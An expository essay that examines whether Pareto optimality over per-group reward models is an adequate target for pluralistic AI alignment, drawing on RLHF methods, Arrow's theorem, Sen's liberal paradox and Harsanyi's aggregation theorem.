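# Is Pareto Optimality over Stakeholder Rewards an Adequate Target for Pluralistic Alignment?

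## The Pareto criterion and the proposal to align AI with it

Pareto optimality is a standard for judging choices that affect several people. An option is Pareto optimal if no other available option would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. The idea comes from welfare economics and is named after Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), an Italian engineer and economist who used it in his work on efficiency and income distribution. Engineers apply the same test to design problems that involve trade-offs between properties of a product.

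In AI research, the idea appears in work on pluralistic alignment. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act according to human intentions and values, and pluralistic alignment starts from the observation that people disagree about both. One proposal is to give each objective, or each group of people, its own numerical reward, and then look for models that nobody could improve on one reward without a loss on another. There are usually many such models, so somebody still has to choose among them. The test also leaves out people for whom nobody built a reward.

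### How a language model learns from comparisons

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Developers then fine-tune it on answers that people have written. But good written answers are expensive, and for qualities like tone or caution there is often no single correct answer to write. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback builds on this.

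Their example comes from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from about 1,500 people in 75 countries. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The person preferred the second answer. Developers collect a great many of these choices and fit a reward model to them, usually a language model whose last layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single number. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of someone preferring answer y to answer z is

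σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here r is the reward. Two answers with equal rewards are each chosen half the time, and an answer one point ahead is chosen about 73% of the time. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding ten points to every answer's reward would leave the probabilities unchanged, and the scale has no natural zero.

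In the last step, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers receive higher rewards. A penalty discourages large changes from the fine-tuned version, because without one the model tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Newer methods such as direct preference optimization skip the separate reward model and train on the comparisons directly, but they are based on the same assumptions about how preferences arise.

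Unlike the question about South Africa, where anyone who voted for Zuma was probably just mistaken, many questions have no single right answer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a single reward treats the people who supply the comparisons as interchangeable, and their conflicts as noisy readings of one shared truth. Suppose a hundred people compare a blunt answer with a gentle one. They might all be indifferent and choose at random, or fifty might strongly want bluntness while the other fifty can't stand it. In both cases the vote is close to 50–50 and the fitted rewards are about equal, so the two cases can't be told apart from the reward model.

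The same problem arises with less even splits. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) explains that the standard model responds to disagreement by shrinking the gap between the two rewards. A 90–10 vote produces a gap of about 2.2 points and a 60–40 vote a gap of about 0.4. The 60–40 gap is the same as if everyone were mildly and equally uncertain. Many developers lose even this information because they record only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues argue that when people really do disagree, fitting a reward is no longer just statistical estimation. It also combines conflicting preferences into a collective one, they say, much as an election does, but with an unstated voting rule.

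Some evidence suggests that alignment training narrows the range of opinion in a model's answers. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) compared models' answers to opinion surveys, before and after alignment, with those of people in Japan and the United States. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the distance from the Japanese answers rose from 0.40 to 0.55, on a scale where zero means identical distributions. The distance also rose in most of the other comparisons. These models are old, and the test does not separate reward-based training from other fine-tuning, so it cannot show how much of the narrowing the single reward caused.

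### Dominance and the front

The obvious remedy is to keep several rewards separate. Each is a proxy reward, a score used in training to stand in for what some person or group wants, and together they form the reward set. Since each option now has several scores, options are compared by Pareto dominance. One option Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of available options that no other available option dominates. Each option in this set is called a front point and has its own trade-off between the rewards.

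Suppose a system affects three groups of people, and its developer can build it in four ways. Each number is one group's reward, and higher is better for that group.

| Option | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 9 |

This example assumes that these four options are the only ones, with no lotteries between them. When all three groups are counted, no option dominates another. But if group 3 has no reward model, perhaps because none of its members took part in the comparisons, the developer sees only the first two numbers in each row, which are (10, 0) for A, (0, 10) for B, (4, 4) for C and (3, 3) for D. C now dominates D because it is better for both remaining groups. Nothing dominates A, which is the best option for group 1, or B, which is the best for group 2. Nothing dominates C either, since A is worse than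 C for group 2 and B is worse than C for group 1. The developer's Pareto front therefore consists of A, B and C.

Dominance does not rank those three. To rank them, the developer has to combine the separate rewards into a single number, which researchers call scalarization. The usual method is a weighted sum, in which each reward is multiplied by a non-negative weight for how much it counts, and the results are added. With weights of 0.7 for group 1 and 0.3 for group 2, A scores 7, C scores 4, and B and D score 3 each. If the weights are swapped, B scores highest. Other methods include taking the product of the rewards or the lowest of them.

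If every weight is positive, an option that maximizes the weighted sum of rewards is on the Pareto front, because any option that dominated it would have a higher sum. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) notes that this can fail when a reward has a weight of zero, since another option may improve that reward without lowering the others. For example, with all the weight on group 1, an option worth (10, 0) ties with one worth (10, 5), so the first may be chosen even though the second is better for group 2.

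The converse needs an extra assumption. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two parties who share a machine and assumes that the machine can draw lots once, at the start, to decide which policy to follow from then on. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions; for a language model, it is the model's way of answering.) Under that assumption, a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximizes some weighted sum of the two parties' expected utilities. Here "Pareto optimal" has the slightly looser meaning that no alternative is strictly better for both. Without lotteries, some points on the Pareto front may maximize no weighted sum. With them, choosing a point on the front is much the same as deciding how much weight to give each party. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi also supports using a weighted sum for group decisions.

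### Kinds of pluralism, and tests for them

Pareto optimality is only one way to account for disagreement. The roadmap by Sorensen and colleagues defines three ways a model could be pluralistic. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. (The "Overton window" is the range of political views that a society finds acceptable.) A steerably pluralistic model faithfully adopts a particular perspective or value when asked. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a given population would.

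*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field by Wu and Bodhwani (2026), illustrates three kinds of pluralistic model with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. The Overton model presents the case for expanding them broadly, for expanding them with exemptions and for keeping things as they are. The steerable model, instructed to prioritise access for people with limited mobility, reasons from that priority. If 50% of residents favour broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, the distributional model gives those answers in those proportions.

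Each of these requires someone to decide first which answers are reasonable, which perspectives a user may ask for, or whose opinions the model should reproduce. Wu and Bodhwani treat the choice of reference population as a separate question and use a hypothetical example to show why it matters. Two groups of equal size choose an answer with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and a model reverses the two probabilities. The overall average is 0.5 for both the humans and the model, so the model looks perfect by that measure.

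Training toward the Pareto front is a form of steerable pluralism in which the user sets a balance between rewards instead of naming a perspective. Sorensen and colleagues describe two benchmarks that fit this proposal. One, the multi-objective benchmark, reports a model's score on every objective separately. The top of its leaderboard consists of all the models that no other model dominates, a set they note "can be quite large". Ranking these models for a particular use requires a scalarization function, which they call a commensurating function. They accept that people will need one, but they demand that whoever combines the scores do so openly and publish all of them, so that others can propose a different trade-off.

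A trade-off steerable benchmark tests whether one model can move along the Pareto front. The tester picks a set of commensurating functions and steers the model toward each in turn. The model should score at least as well on a given function when steered toward it as when steered toward any of the others. One possible overall score is the sum of the model's scores on each function when steered toward it, which rewards both overall quality and responsiveness to steering. Many philosophers hold that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no rate of exchange exists between them. The roadmap concedes that the benchmark cannot accommodate this view, because commensurating functions set such rates.

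### Rewards for attributes and rewards for people

The rewards discussed so far belong to groups of people, but in most of the technical work they score attributes of text. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023), the best-known statement of the proposal, opens with a summarizer that has one reward for completeness and another for factuality. *Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes aligning models with "diverse human values", and in its experiments these values are harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, as scored by downloaded reward models. Its method lets a "dominant coalition" make gains at the temporary expense of a minority, but the minority is an objective such as humour rather than a group of people.

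People usually enter the analysis as weights on objectives. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (Tsoi and Dönmez, 2026) describes stakeholders, the people or groups a system affects, as weighting the same objectives differently. Some pairs of attributes hardly need weighting. In a dataset with human ratings, helpfulness and correctness favoured different answers in under 3% of comparisons, and a single model could improve on both. Helpfulness and brevity favoured different answers in 77%, and a model had to give up some of one for the other. These figures are useful, but they measure conflict between qualities of an answer. A developer can't learn from them how many people are on either side, or who they are.

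Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, make the underlying assumption explicit. In their model, each group has its own weights for the objectives, but the reward for each objective is the same for everybody. Two groups can therefore disagree about how much safety matters compared with helpfulness, but not about which answer is safer. That seems a serious restriction, since much real disagreement is about how well an answer meets an objective, such as whether a joke is harmful or whether a one-sided answer is helpful.

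Rewards that represent people avoid the restriction. The roadmap's jury-pluralistic benchmark also covers this case. Each member of a chosen jury has a reward, and a welfare function (a rule that ranks options using everyone's utilities) combines them. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) set out two conditions that either approach would have to meet to serve a varied public. The reward set must include everything that any stakeholder considers relevant, and the choice of policy must reflect the interests of all stakeholders. The first condition is demanding because one standard psychological theory of human values would call for ten objectives, while most existing methods work efficiently with only two to four. Using one reward per person or group could require far more than ten.

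It also matters whether stakeholders can each have their own front point or must share one. If one reader wants complete summaries and another wants cautious ones, each can have a private setting. Critch considers systems that people must share, such as a powerful AI system that two nations deploy jointly or a household robot that a couple buys together. The robot cannot vacuum the living room at six in the morning for one partner and leave it quiet for the other. When a system's behaviour affects several groups at once, one front point must hold for all of them. In the example of groups 1, 2 and 3, the developer likewise picks one option for all three.

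### Three claims about Pareto optimality

People who recommend Pareto optimality as a target for AI may be making any of three claims, and an argument for one may not support the others.

1. No available alternative should dominate the system that a developer builds.
2. A developer should cover the front, which means producing a range of models, or one adjustable model, that reaches the different front points.
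3. Any front point is acceptable.

The first is largely uncontroversial. Critch assumes that parties negotiating over a shared machine will look for a Pareto optimal policy, and leaves the priority each party gets to be settled by bargaining. The parties seem to have little reason to knowingly accept a policy that isn't Pareto optimal, at least if the rewards capture everything they care about.

The second is the distinctive claim of the technical literature. Rame and colleagues aim for a "set of Pareto-optimal networks" instead of a single one, and *Which Preferences to Train On?* likewise proposes a model that adapts to whatever balance the user specifies. The case for this is partly about who has the power to decide. A developer who trains one model must fix the trade-off in advance, without knowing what users want, so engineers end up making the decision. If the trade-off stays open until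 after training, the people concerned can see the alternatives and choose for themselves.

Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, make the same case for groups of people whose membership is unknown. They treat every recorded comparison as an objective, which a policy either satisfies or fails. They prove that, if the comparisons contain no errors, the policy that is best for any one group is Pareto optimal over all the comparisons. A search for the Pareto front can therefore find each group's best policy. The proof covers the groups whose members supplied comparisons.

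None of these researchers makes the third claim, and several reject it. Vamplew and colleagues want a consultation or a vote to settle which policy runs, or else a rule that represents all parties. Rame and colleagues endorse "personalization within bounds" because they worry that unlimited choice would reinforce people's biases and polarize public debate. Sorensen and colleagues also want steering to stay within an acceptable range.

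Still, it is easy to rely on the third claim without stating it. A developer who releases one model and defends its trade-off by saying that nothing dominates it relies on this claim. So does a developer who offers an adjustable model with no limits on the setting, because every available setting must then be suitable for whoever selects it. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns of a related problem, that a method can account for diverse preferences throughout training and still end by reducing several acceptable answers to one selected target.

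## What social choice theory shows about the Pareto criterion

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into a decision. French mathematicians such as Borda and Condorcet founded it in the late eighteenth century with their work on voting, and the economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form around 1950. Most of its famous theorems assume some version of the Pareto criterion, so theorists have long studied how much the criterion can settle, and some have concluded that it is sometimes wrong.

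### Why economists adopted the criterion

Economists adopted the Pareto criterion mainly because it let them avoid comparing one person's utility with another's. Amartya Sen's Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999), traces the change to the 1930s. Until then, utilitarian economists such as Alfred Marshall and Arthur Pigou had judged a policy by the total utility it produced, which meant weighing one person's gain against another's loss. Lionel Robbins and others then persuaded the profession that these comparisons had no scientific basis. "Every mind is inscrutable to every other mind," Robbins wrote in 1938. Economists were left with the Pareto criterion as their one basic test of whether a change is an improvement.

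The Pareto criterion requires only each person's ranking of the options, so doubling all of one person's utilities, or adding fifty to each, doesn't change the result.

This is an advantage when the utilities are learned rewards. If a developer fits separate reward models to two groups' comparisons, nothing in those comparisons shows that a point for one group matters as much as a point for the other. The developer has to assume a relative weight to add the rewards up, but not to check for dominance. In the running example, option C is better than option D for groups 1 and 2 whatever units their rewards come in.

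The other argument for the criterion is that it respects unanimity. If everyone prefers x to y, choosing y goes against everyone's wishes and must be based on something other than what these people want. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, describes the principle as the idea that a preference all members of society share is compelling for society, and remarks that philosophers have rarely criticised it. Sensible methods do not automatically meet the criterion, since some standard ways of learning a single reward can violate it.

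### What the criterion leaves open

If two people disagree about which of two options is better, the Pareto criterion does not rank those options, however lopsided the disagreement is. For example, if a new policy would save a million people from serious illness and slightly annoy one other person, neither the new policy nor the old one dominates the other.

A very unequal option can easily be Pareto optimal. Options A and B in the running example are both on the Pareto front, although each gives one group 10 and another nothing. More generally, if there is a fixed amount of something that everyone wants more of, giving all of it to one person is Pareto optimal, because anyone else's share would have to come from that person. Extreme trade-offs between attributes can also be Pareto optimal. If a self-driving car has one reward for speed and another for safety, always driving as fast as possible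 could be Pareto optimal, and so could never driving at all.

In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970, expanded 2017), Sen imagines an economy in which some people live in luxury while others are close to starvation, and feeding the hungry would cut into the pleasures of the rich. Such a society, he writes, can be "Pareto optimal and still be perfectly disgusting" (2017 edition, quoted in Deneulin and Clausen, 2018).

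An option on the front is also not necessarily better than every option off it. If the developer again counts only groups 1 and 2, D, worth (3, 3), is off the front, while A, worth (10, 0), is on it. A does not dominate D, since group 2 is much worse off under A. Replacing D with A would reach the front but reduce group 2's reward from 3 to 0. By the Pareto criterion, only the move from D to C is an improvement.

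Sen does not regard an incomplete ranking as a defect in itself. Deneulin and Clausen explain that in the expanded book he distinguishes an optimal option, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal one, which is merely not worse than any other. Insisting on an optimal option can be a mistake. In an old philosophical story, a donkey starves between two identical haystacks because it can't decide which is better. Sen gives climate policy as a real-life example, where people do nothing while they argue about whether to put a price on carbon or ban certain activities, even though either would be better than doing nothing.

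The options on a Pareto front are maximal in Sen's sense, which is a fair reason to use the criterion to discard bad options rather than to pick the best one. However, it is a weak test for discarding them, since it would not rule out doing nothing about climate change if a single mine owner preferred that.

### Arrow's theorem

It would be natural to keep the Pareto criterion for the easy cases and add a rule for the rest. Arrow asked which rules could do this using only people's rankings of the options. He looked for a rule that meets four conditions:

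1. *Unrestricted domain.* Whatever rankings people have, the rule produces a complete and transitive social ranking. (Complete means that it compares every pair of options. Transitive means that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.)
2. *Pareto.* If everyone prefers x to y, the social ranking puts x above y.
3. *Independence.* The social ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank x and y, and not on their views about other options.
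4. *Non-dictatorship.* There is no one person whose every strict preference becomes the social preference regardless of what the others want.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions if there are at least three options and a finite group of at least two people. Majority voting, for example, fails the first condition, as Condorcet knew. Suppose one person ranks three options x, y, z, another ranks them y, z, x, and a third ranks them z, x, y. Two of the three prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x, so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

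A dictatorship, by contrast, meets the other three conditions. It meets the Pareto condition because if everyone prefers x to y, then the dictator does too. If group 1 were the dictator in the running example, it would choose A, which is on the Pareto front. The Pareto condition therefore does not prevent one party from deciding everything, and Arrow needed a separate condition to rule that out.

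The Pareto ranking puts x above y when x dominates y and otherwise leaves the two unranked. It is transitive, has no dictator, and meets the Pareto and independence conditions. It avoids Arrow's theorem only because it is incomplete. Calling every unranked pair equally good would make the ranking complete, but it would no longer be transitive. When the groups counted are 1 and 2, neither A nor C dominates the other, so they would be equally good, and so would A and D. Transitivity would then require C and D to be equally good, but C dominates D.

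Sen showed in 1970 that replacing rankings with numerical utilities does not avoid Arrow's impossibility result if one person's utilities cannot be compared with another's. He recommends using more information, including comparisons between people. Welfare functions such as the sum or the minimum of utilities rely on these comparisons. But anyone who uses one gives up what first attracted economists to the Pareto criterion, which is that it requires no comparisons between people.

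A milder idea is to relax unanimity and prefer x to y whenever almost everybody does. This would favor the policy that helps a million people and annoys one, but it can also lead to cycles. Suppose a hundred people rank a hundred options. The first person ranks them from 1 to 100, the second ranks them from 2 to 100 and puts option 1 last, the third starts at 3 and ends with 1 and 2, and so on. Then 99 people prefer option 1 to option 2, a different 99 prefer option 2 to option 3, and so on round to option 100, which 99 people prefer to option 1. Whichever option is chosen, there is another that 99 people prefer. This example is contrived, and real preferences may seldom form such a pattern, but *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2025) proves that even a very limited extension of the Pareto principle cannot guarantee a social ranking without cycles.

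### Why the front grows with the number of rewards

Counting more people makes the Pareto criterion less decisive. In the running example, the developer can discard D only by leaving out group 3.

In general, adding a reward can bring options onto the Pareto front, but it can remove an option only if another option ties with it on every existing reward. Suppose option x is on the front and the developer adds a reward. For another option y to dominate x now, y must be at least as good as x on all the old rewards. If y were better on any of them, it would already have dominated x, so the two must tie on all of them. For example, suppose two options on the front are both worth (10, 0) to two groups. If the developer adds a third group that slightly prefers the second option, the first drops off the front.

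How fast does the front grow? Imagine n options whose rewards are random numbers, with each reward independent of the others and no ties. Let E(k, n) be the expected number of options on the front when there are k rewards. With one reward, only the best option is on the front, so E(1, n) = 1. For more rewards, the following recursion holds:

E(k, n) = E(k − 1, 1)/1 + E(k − 1, 2)/2 + … + E(k − 1, n)/n.

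The formula can be proved by ranking the options from best to worst on the last reward. Only options ranked above the i-th can dominate it, because the others are worse on that reward. An option ranked above it dominates it if it is also better on the remaining k − 1 rewards. So the i-th option is on the front exactly when none of the first i options dominates it on those k − 1 rewards. Since the rewards are independent, each of these i options has the same chance of being undominated on those rewards, which is E(k − 1, i)/i. Adding up these chances for every rank i gives the formula.

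With two rewards and 100 options, the formula becomes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, which is about 5.2. Applying it repeatedly gives the rest of these figures:

| Number of independent rewards | Expected front among 100 options |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 14.3 |
| 4 | 27.9 |
| 5 | 43.9 |
| 10 | 93.8 |

With two rewards, the Pareto criterion eliminates about 95 of the 100 options. With ten rewards, the number that one standard theory of human values would call for, it eliminates about six.

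Real rewards are not independent, and positive correlation between them shrinks the front. With two groups and 100 options, the front would contain one option if the groups ranked them identically and all 100 if they ranked them in exactly opposite orders. Most groups presumably agree about a great deal, such as that an answer should be in a language the user can read, so ten real groups would probably leave far fewer than 94 options on the front. But a competent developer would discard the options that everyone dislikes anyway, and people's rewards are likely to conflict more over the remaining options.

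A developer can therefore make the criterion look more decisive than it should be by leaving people out.

### The liberal paradox

The problems so far arise because the Pareto criterion rules out too little. Sen argued in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that it can also rule out too much. His example has two people, whom later writers call Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sexual content. Either Prude reads the book, Lewd reads it, or nobody does.

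Prude would like nobody to read it. Failing that, Prude would rather read it personally than expose Lewd to its influence. Lewd would enjoy the book, but would enjoy even more the thought of Prude having to read it. Their rankings are as follows:

| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |

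Now suppose society accepts a very modest form of liberalism, in which people may decide for themselves what they read. If the choice is between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it, Prude should decide, so "nobody reads" ranks above "Prude reads". If the choice is between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, Lewd should decide, so "Lewd reads" ranks above "nobody reads". Both prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so by the Pareto principle "Prude reads" ranks above "Lewd reads". Together, these rankings make "Prude reads" better than "Lewd reads", which is better than "nobody reads", which is better than "Prude reads", so each option is worse than one of the others.

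The problem extends beyond this book. Sen's condition of minimal liberalism requires only that at least two people each have at least one pair of options whose social ranking follows their own preference. The options could differ only in something as trivial as whether that person sleeps on their back or their side. Sen proved that any rule that accepts every possible set of preferences and meets both this condition and the Pareto condition will sometimes produce a cycle. The result holds without Arrow's independence condition and without requiring a fully transitive ranking.

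In the example, the Pareto front consists of "Prude reads" and "nobody reads". If both people decide for themselves, Prude leaves the book alone and Lewd reads it. This is the only outcome that respects both people's rights, and the only one off the front. The paradox therefore challenges the weakest claim for Pareto optimality, that no available alternative should dominate the system a developer builds. Covering the front doesn't help, because a developer could offer a dial that reaches every point on it and still no setting would let both people make their own choice.

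In Sen's example, Prude and Lewd agree only that Prude reading the book is better than Lewd reading it. A passage quoted in *Lewd and Prude* (2009), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, mistakenly calls Prude's reading the book their "joint first preference", but Prude would most like nobody to read it. The two also agree for opposite reasons, since Prude wants to keep Lewd from being corrupted and Lewd wants Prude to be corrupted. Mongin calls agreement of this general kind "spurious unanimity". He argues that when people express the same preference for different reasons, their agreement has much less claim to bind society. If he is right, the argument from unanimity is weakest for the one shared preference that Sen's cycle depends on.

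Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell found a wider conflict in 2001, which *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* also discusses. They proved that any social ranking that depends on something besides people's utilities, such as fairness or rights, violates either the Pareto principle or continuity. (A continuous ranking doesn't reverse a strict preference because of an arbitrarily small change.) Suppose each person has the same utility in two situations, but the ranking places one higher because it is fairer. If everyone in the other situation becomes slightly better off, and the gain is small enough, a continuous ranking still places the fairer situation higher, even though everyone prefers the other.

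Kaplow and Shavell treated this as an argument against fairness, while Sen treated his result as a reason to doubt the Pareto principle. Both conclusions are consistent with the mathematics. But it seems reasonable to accept a small loss to everyone to protect an important right, and anyone who accepts this has to treat the Pareto criterion as a strong presumption with exceptions.

### Replies to the paradox

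The most common reply is that Prude and Lewd can make a contract in which Prude promises to read the book on condition that Lewd doesn't. The result is Pareto optimal, and both prefer it to what would happen without a deal. It also violates nobody's rights, since a right to decide what you read presumably includes a right to bargain over it.

It is hard to call this arrangement liberal, because someone would have to check that Prude reads the book. Once Lewd has promised not to read it, Prude would prefer not to read it either. In one variant, Prude chooses first and reads the book voluntarily, knowing that Lewd will otherwise read it. This avoids the need for a promise, but it depends on the order in which people choose. Consent can also be weak evidence that an outcome is good. Deneulin and Clausen quote Sen's observation that workers may accept terrible wages because they would starve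 without a contract, which doesn't make those wages desirable.

Even if the contract is acceptable, Prude and Lewd have to make it themselves. A developer who works out that both would sign, and then builds a system that gives Prude the book, has predicted their consent but not obtained it. The contract reply shows how people with rights can reach the Pareto front if they want to, but it doesn't justify anyone else putting them there.

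Another reply is to limit the rights. In 1974 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed that a person's claim should lapse when insisting on it would lead other people to use their own rights to bring about something the person likes even less than what they refused. If Prude refuses to read the book, Lewd will read it, and Prude considers that worse than reading it himself. Prude's claim therefore lapses, and "Prude reads" wins without a cycle. Gibbard's weaker rights are consistent with the Pareto principle whatever people's preferences are. The drawback is that Prude loses his right because of what Lewd would do with his.

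Critics have also suggested protecting only private choices that nobody else objects to. Sen (1971) answered that a liberalism this weak avoids the conflict only because it demands nothing beyond the Pareto principle. If I want to sleep on my back and nobody minds, doing so makes one person better off and nobody worse off, so the Pareto principle already supports it. Rights matter mostly when somebody does object, and in those cases the proposal offers no protection.

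Robert Nozick instead kept the rights without weakening them, but held that they don't contribute to a social ranking. People exercise their rights, which fixes certain facts about the world, and society may then choose among whatever options remain. Prude doesn't read, Lewd does, and there is nothing left for society to decide. This removes the cycle but accepts the dominated outcome, so it does little to defend the Pareto criterion as a test of final results.

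The last set of replies keeps both principles but changes the preferences they are applied to. Julian Blau argued in 1975 that the paradox arises only when people have meddlesome preferences, meaning preferences about other people's private lives. Suppose we ignore these and count only each person's preferences about their own reading. Prude is then indifferent between Lewd reading the book and nobody reading it, but prefers either to reading it personally. Lewd most wants to read it and is indifferent between the other two options. "Lewd reads" therefore dominates both alternatives, so the liberal outcome is the only point on the Pareto front.

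John Harsanyi, whose theorem supports weighted sums, proposed a narrower exclusion. He thought that a utilitarian should disregard antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice, while still giving the people who have them the same weight as anyone else. This works well in another of Gibbard's examples. Alice loves blue and hates red, and her neighbour Bob loves green and hates yellow. Left alone, she paints her house blue and he paints his green. But they loathe each other so much that each would accept a house in the colour they hate to make the other do the same. The Pareto criterion therefore ranks a red house for Alice and a yellow one for Bob above the blue and green houses. If we disregard the spite, the criterion favours the colours they like.

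Harsanyi's exclusion helps less with Sen's example. Lewd's wish to see Prude suffer through the novel might qualify as malice, but Prude's wish to protect Lewd is sincere moral concern, so Prude would still want to stop Lewd from reading it if we excluded only malice. To be sure of removing the conflict, we would have to exclude every preference about other people's private conduct. Many of those seem worth keeping, such as a parent's wish that a chatbot not encourage somebody else's child to stop eating.

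Whichever exclusion a developer adopts, the Pareto criterion is no longer neutral about what people want, because somebody has to decide which wishes count. The exclusion would also be difficult to apply to ordinary preference data, because a recorded comparison shows that a person preferred one answer to another, but not whether they preferred it for their own use or because they wanted other people to receive it.

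## Harsanyi's theorem and the weights it leaves open

The Pareto criterion does not rank options when people disagree about which is better, but it settles much more once a society has to rank gambles as well as sure things. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) proved that if a society respects unanimous preferences about gambles and is itself consistent about risk, it must rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. This theorem is the main theoretical reason for adding rewards together, but it does not fix the weights, and it assumes that everyone agrees about the probabilities.

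The result doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, which applies to rules that must work for every possible set of rankings. Harsanyi considered a single fixed set of preferences, so the weights could differ for another set. He also used preferences about gambles, which contain more information than a ranking of sure options.

### The theorem and its proof

Harsanyi relied on expected utility theory. Suppose you prefer bananas to strawberries and strawberries to coconuts, and we arbitrarily set the utility of a coconut at 0 and a banana at 1. If you'd be equally happy with a strawberry or a gamble with a 70% chance of a banana and a 30% chance of a coconut, then a strawberry has a utility of 0.7 for you. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if your preferences about gambles meet a few conditions, every outcome has a utility like this, and you always prefer the gamble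 with the higher expected utility, which is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability.

One of the conditions, independence, requires that if you prefer one gamble to another, you still prefer it when both also carry the same chance of some third outcome.

Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state the theorem for any number of people. Its assumptions are as follows:

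1. Each person's preferences about gambles follow expected utility theory.
2. Society's preferences do too.
3. Everybody, including society, uses the same probabilities.
4. If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is society. If at least one person prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, society prefers the first.

It follows that, for every gamble p,

W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b,

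where W is society's utility, U₁ to Uₙ are the individuals' utilities, b is a constant and all the weights a₁ to aₙ are positive.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use little more than coin tosses to prove that the utilities add up instead of combining in some more complicated way. With two people, Ann and Bob, we can scale each person's utilities from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best, and society's from 0 when both get their worst to 1 when both get their best. We want to find x, society's utility when Ann gets something worth a to her and Bob gets something worth s to him.

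In one gamble on a fair coin, both people get these things on heads and their worst outcomes on tails. In another, heads gives Ann her thing and Bob his worst outcome, and tails does the reverse. Ann has a 50% chance of a and a 50% chance of 0 in either gamble, so she is indifferent between them. So is Bob, with s in place of a. Society must therefore be indifferent too. Its expected utility is x/2 for the first gamble. For the second, it is half the sum of society's utilities for "only Ann gets her thing" and "only Bob gets his thing", so x equals that sum.

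To find them, note that Ann is indifferent between getting her thing for certain and having a probability a of her best outcome and otherwise her worst. If Bob gets his worst outcome either way, society must again be indifferent. Let w be society's utility for Ann getting her best outcome while Bob gets his worst. Then "only Ann gets her thing" is worth a × w. By the same reasoning, "only Bob gets his thing" is worth s × v, where v is society's utility for Bob getting his best outcome while Ann gets her worst. Therefore

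x = wa + vs.

This proof assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur with any outcome for Bob. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think this assumption is harmless, since an ethical theory can consider merely possible situations, and there are longer proofs that do without it.

The argument depends mostly on comparing the two coin tosses. In one, Ann and Bob win or lose together, and in the other, exactly one of them wins. Anyone who thinks it matters whether good luck is shared will want to dispute this step.

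The theorem also assumes that people can compare any two gambles. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, relax this by allowing each person several utility functions. A person considers one gamble at least as good as another only if all of these functions rank it at least as high, and reserves judgment if the functions rank the two gambles differently. They add the principle that if nobody thinks x is at least as good as y, society shouldn't think so either. They prove that society then also needs several utility functions. For every way of picking one function from each person, society's set must include some weighted sum of the chosen functions, so it has to reflect its members' doubts.

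### Where equal weights might come from

The proof requires only that w and v be positive and, on this scale, add up to 1. But w is society's utility for Ann having everything she wants while Bob has nothing he wants, and Ann and Bob will disagree about how high that should be. Weights of 0.999 and 0.001 satisfy all four assumptions. As Mongin and Pivato point out, Harsanyi recognised in 1955 that each observer would have their own set of weights.

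A demand for equal weights doesn't help until somebody fixes the units of utility. If we double Ann's utilities and halve her weight, society's ranking stays the same, so we can make any set of positive weights equal by choosing suitable units. To make the demand meaningful, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, which holds that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Society must then use the same utility function for everyone and weight everyone equally. However, the principle requires us to know when Ann and Bob are equally well off, which the Pareto criterion does not.

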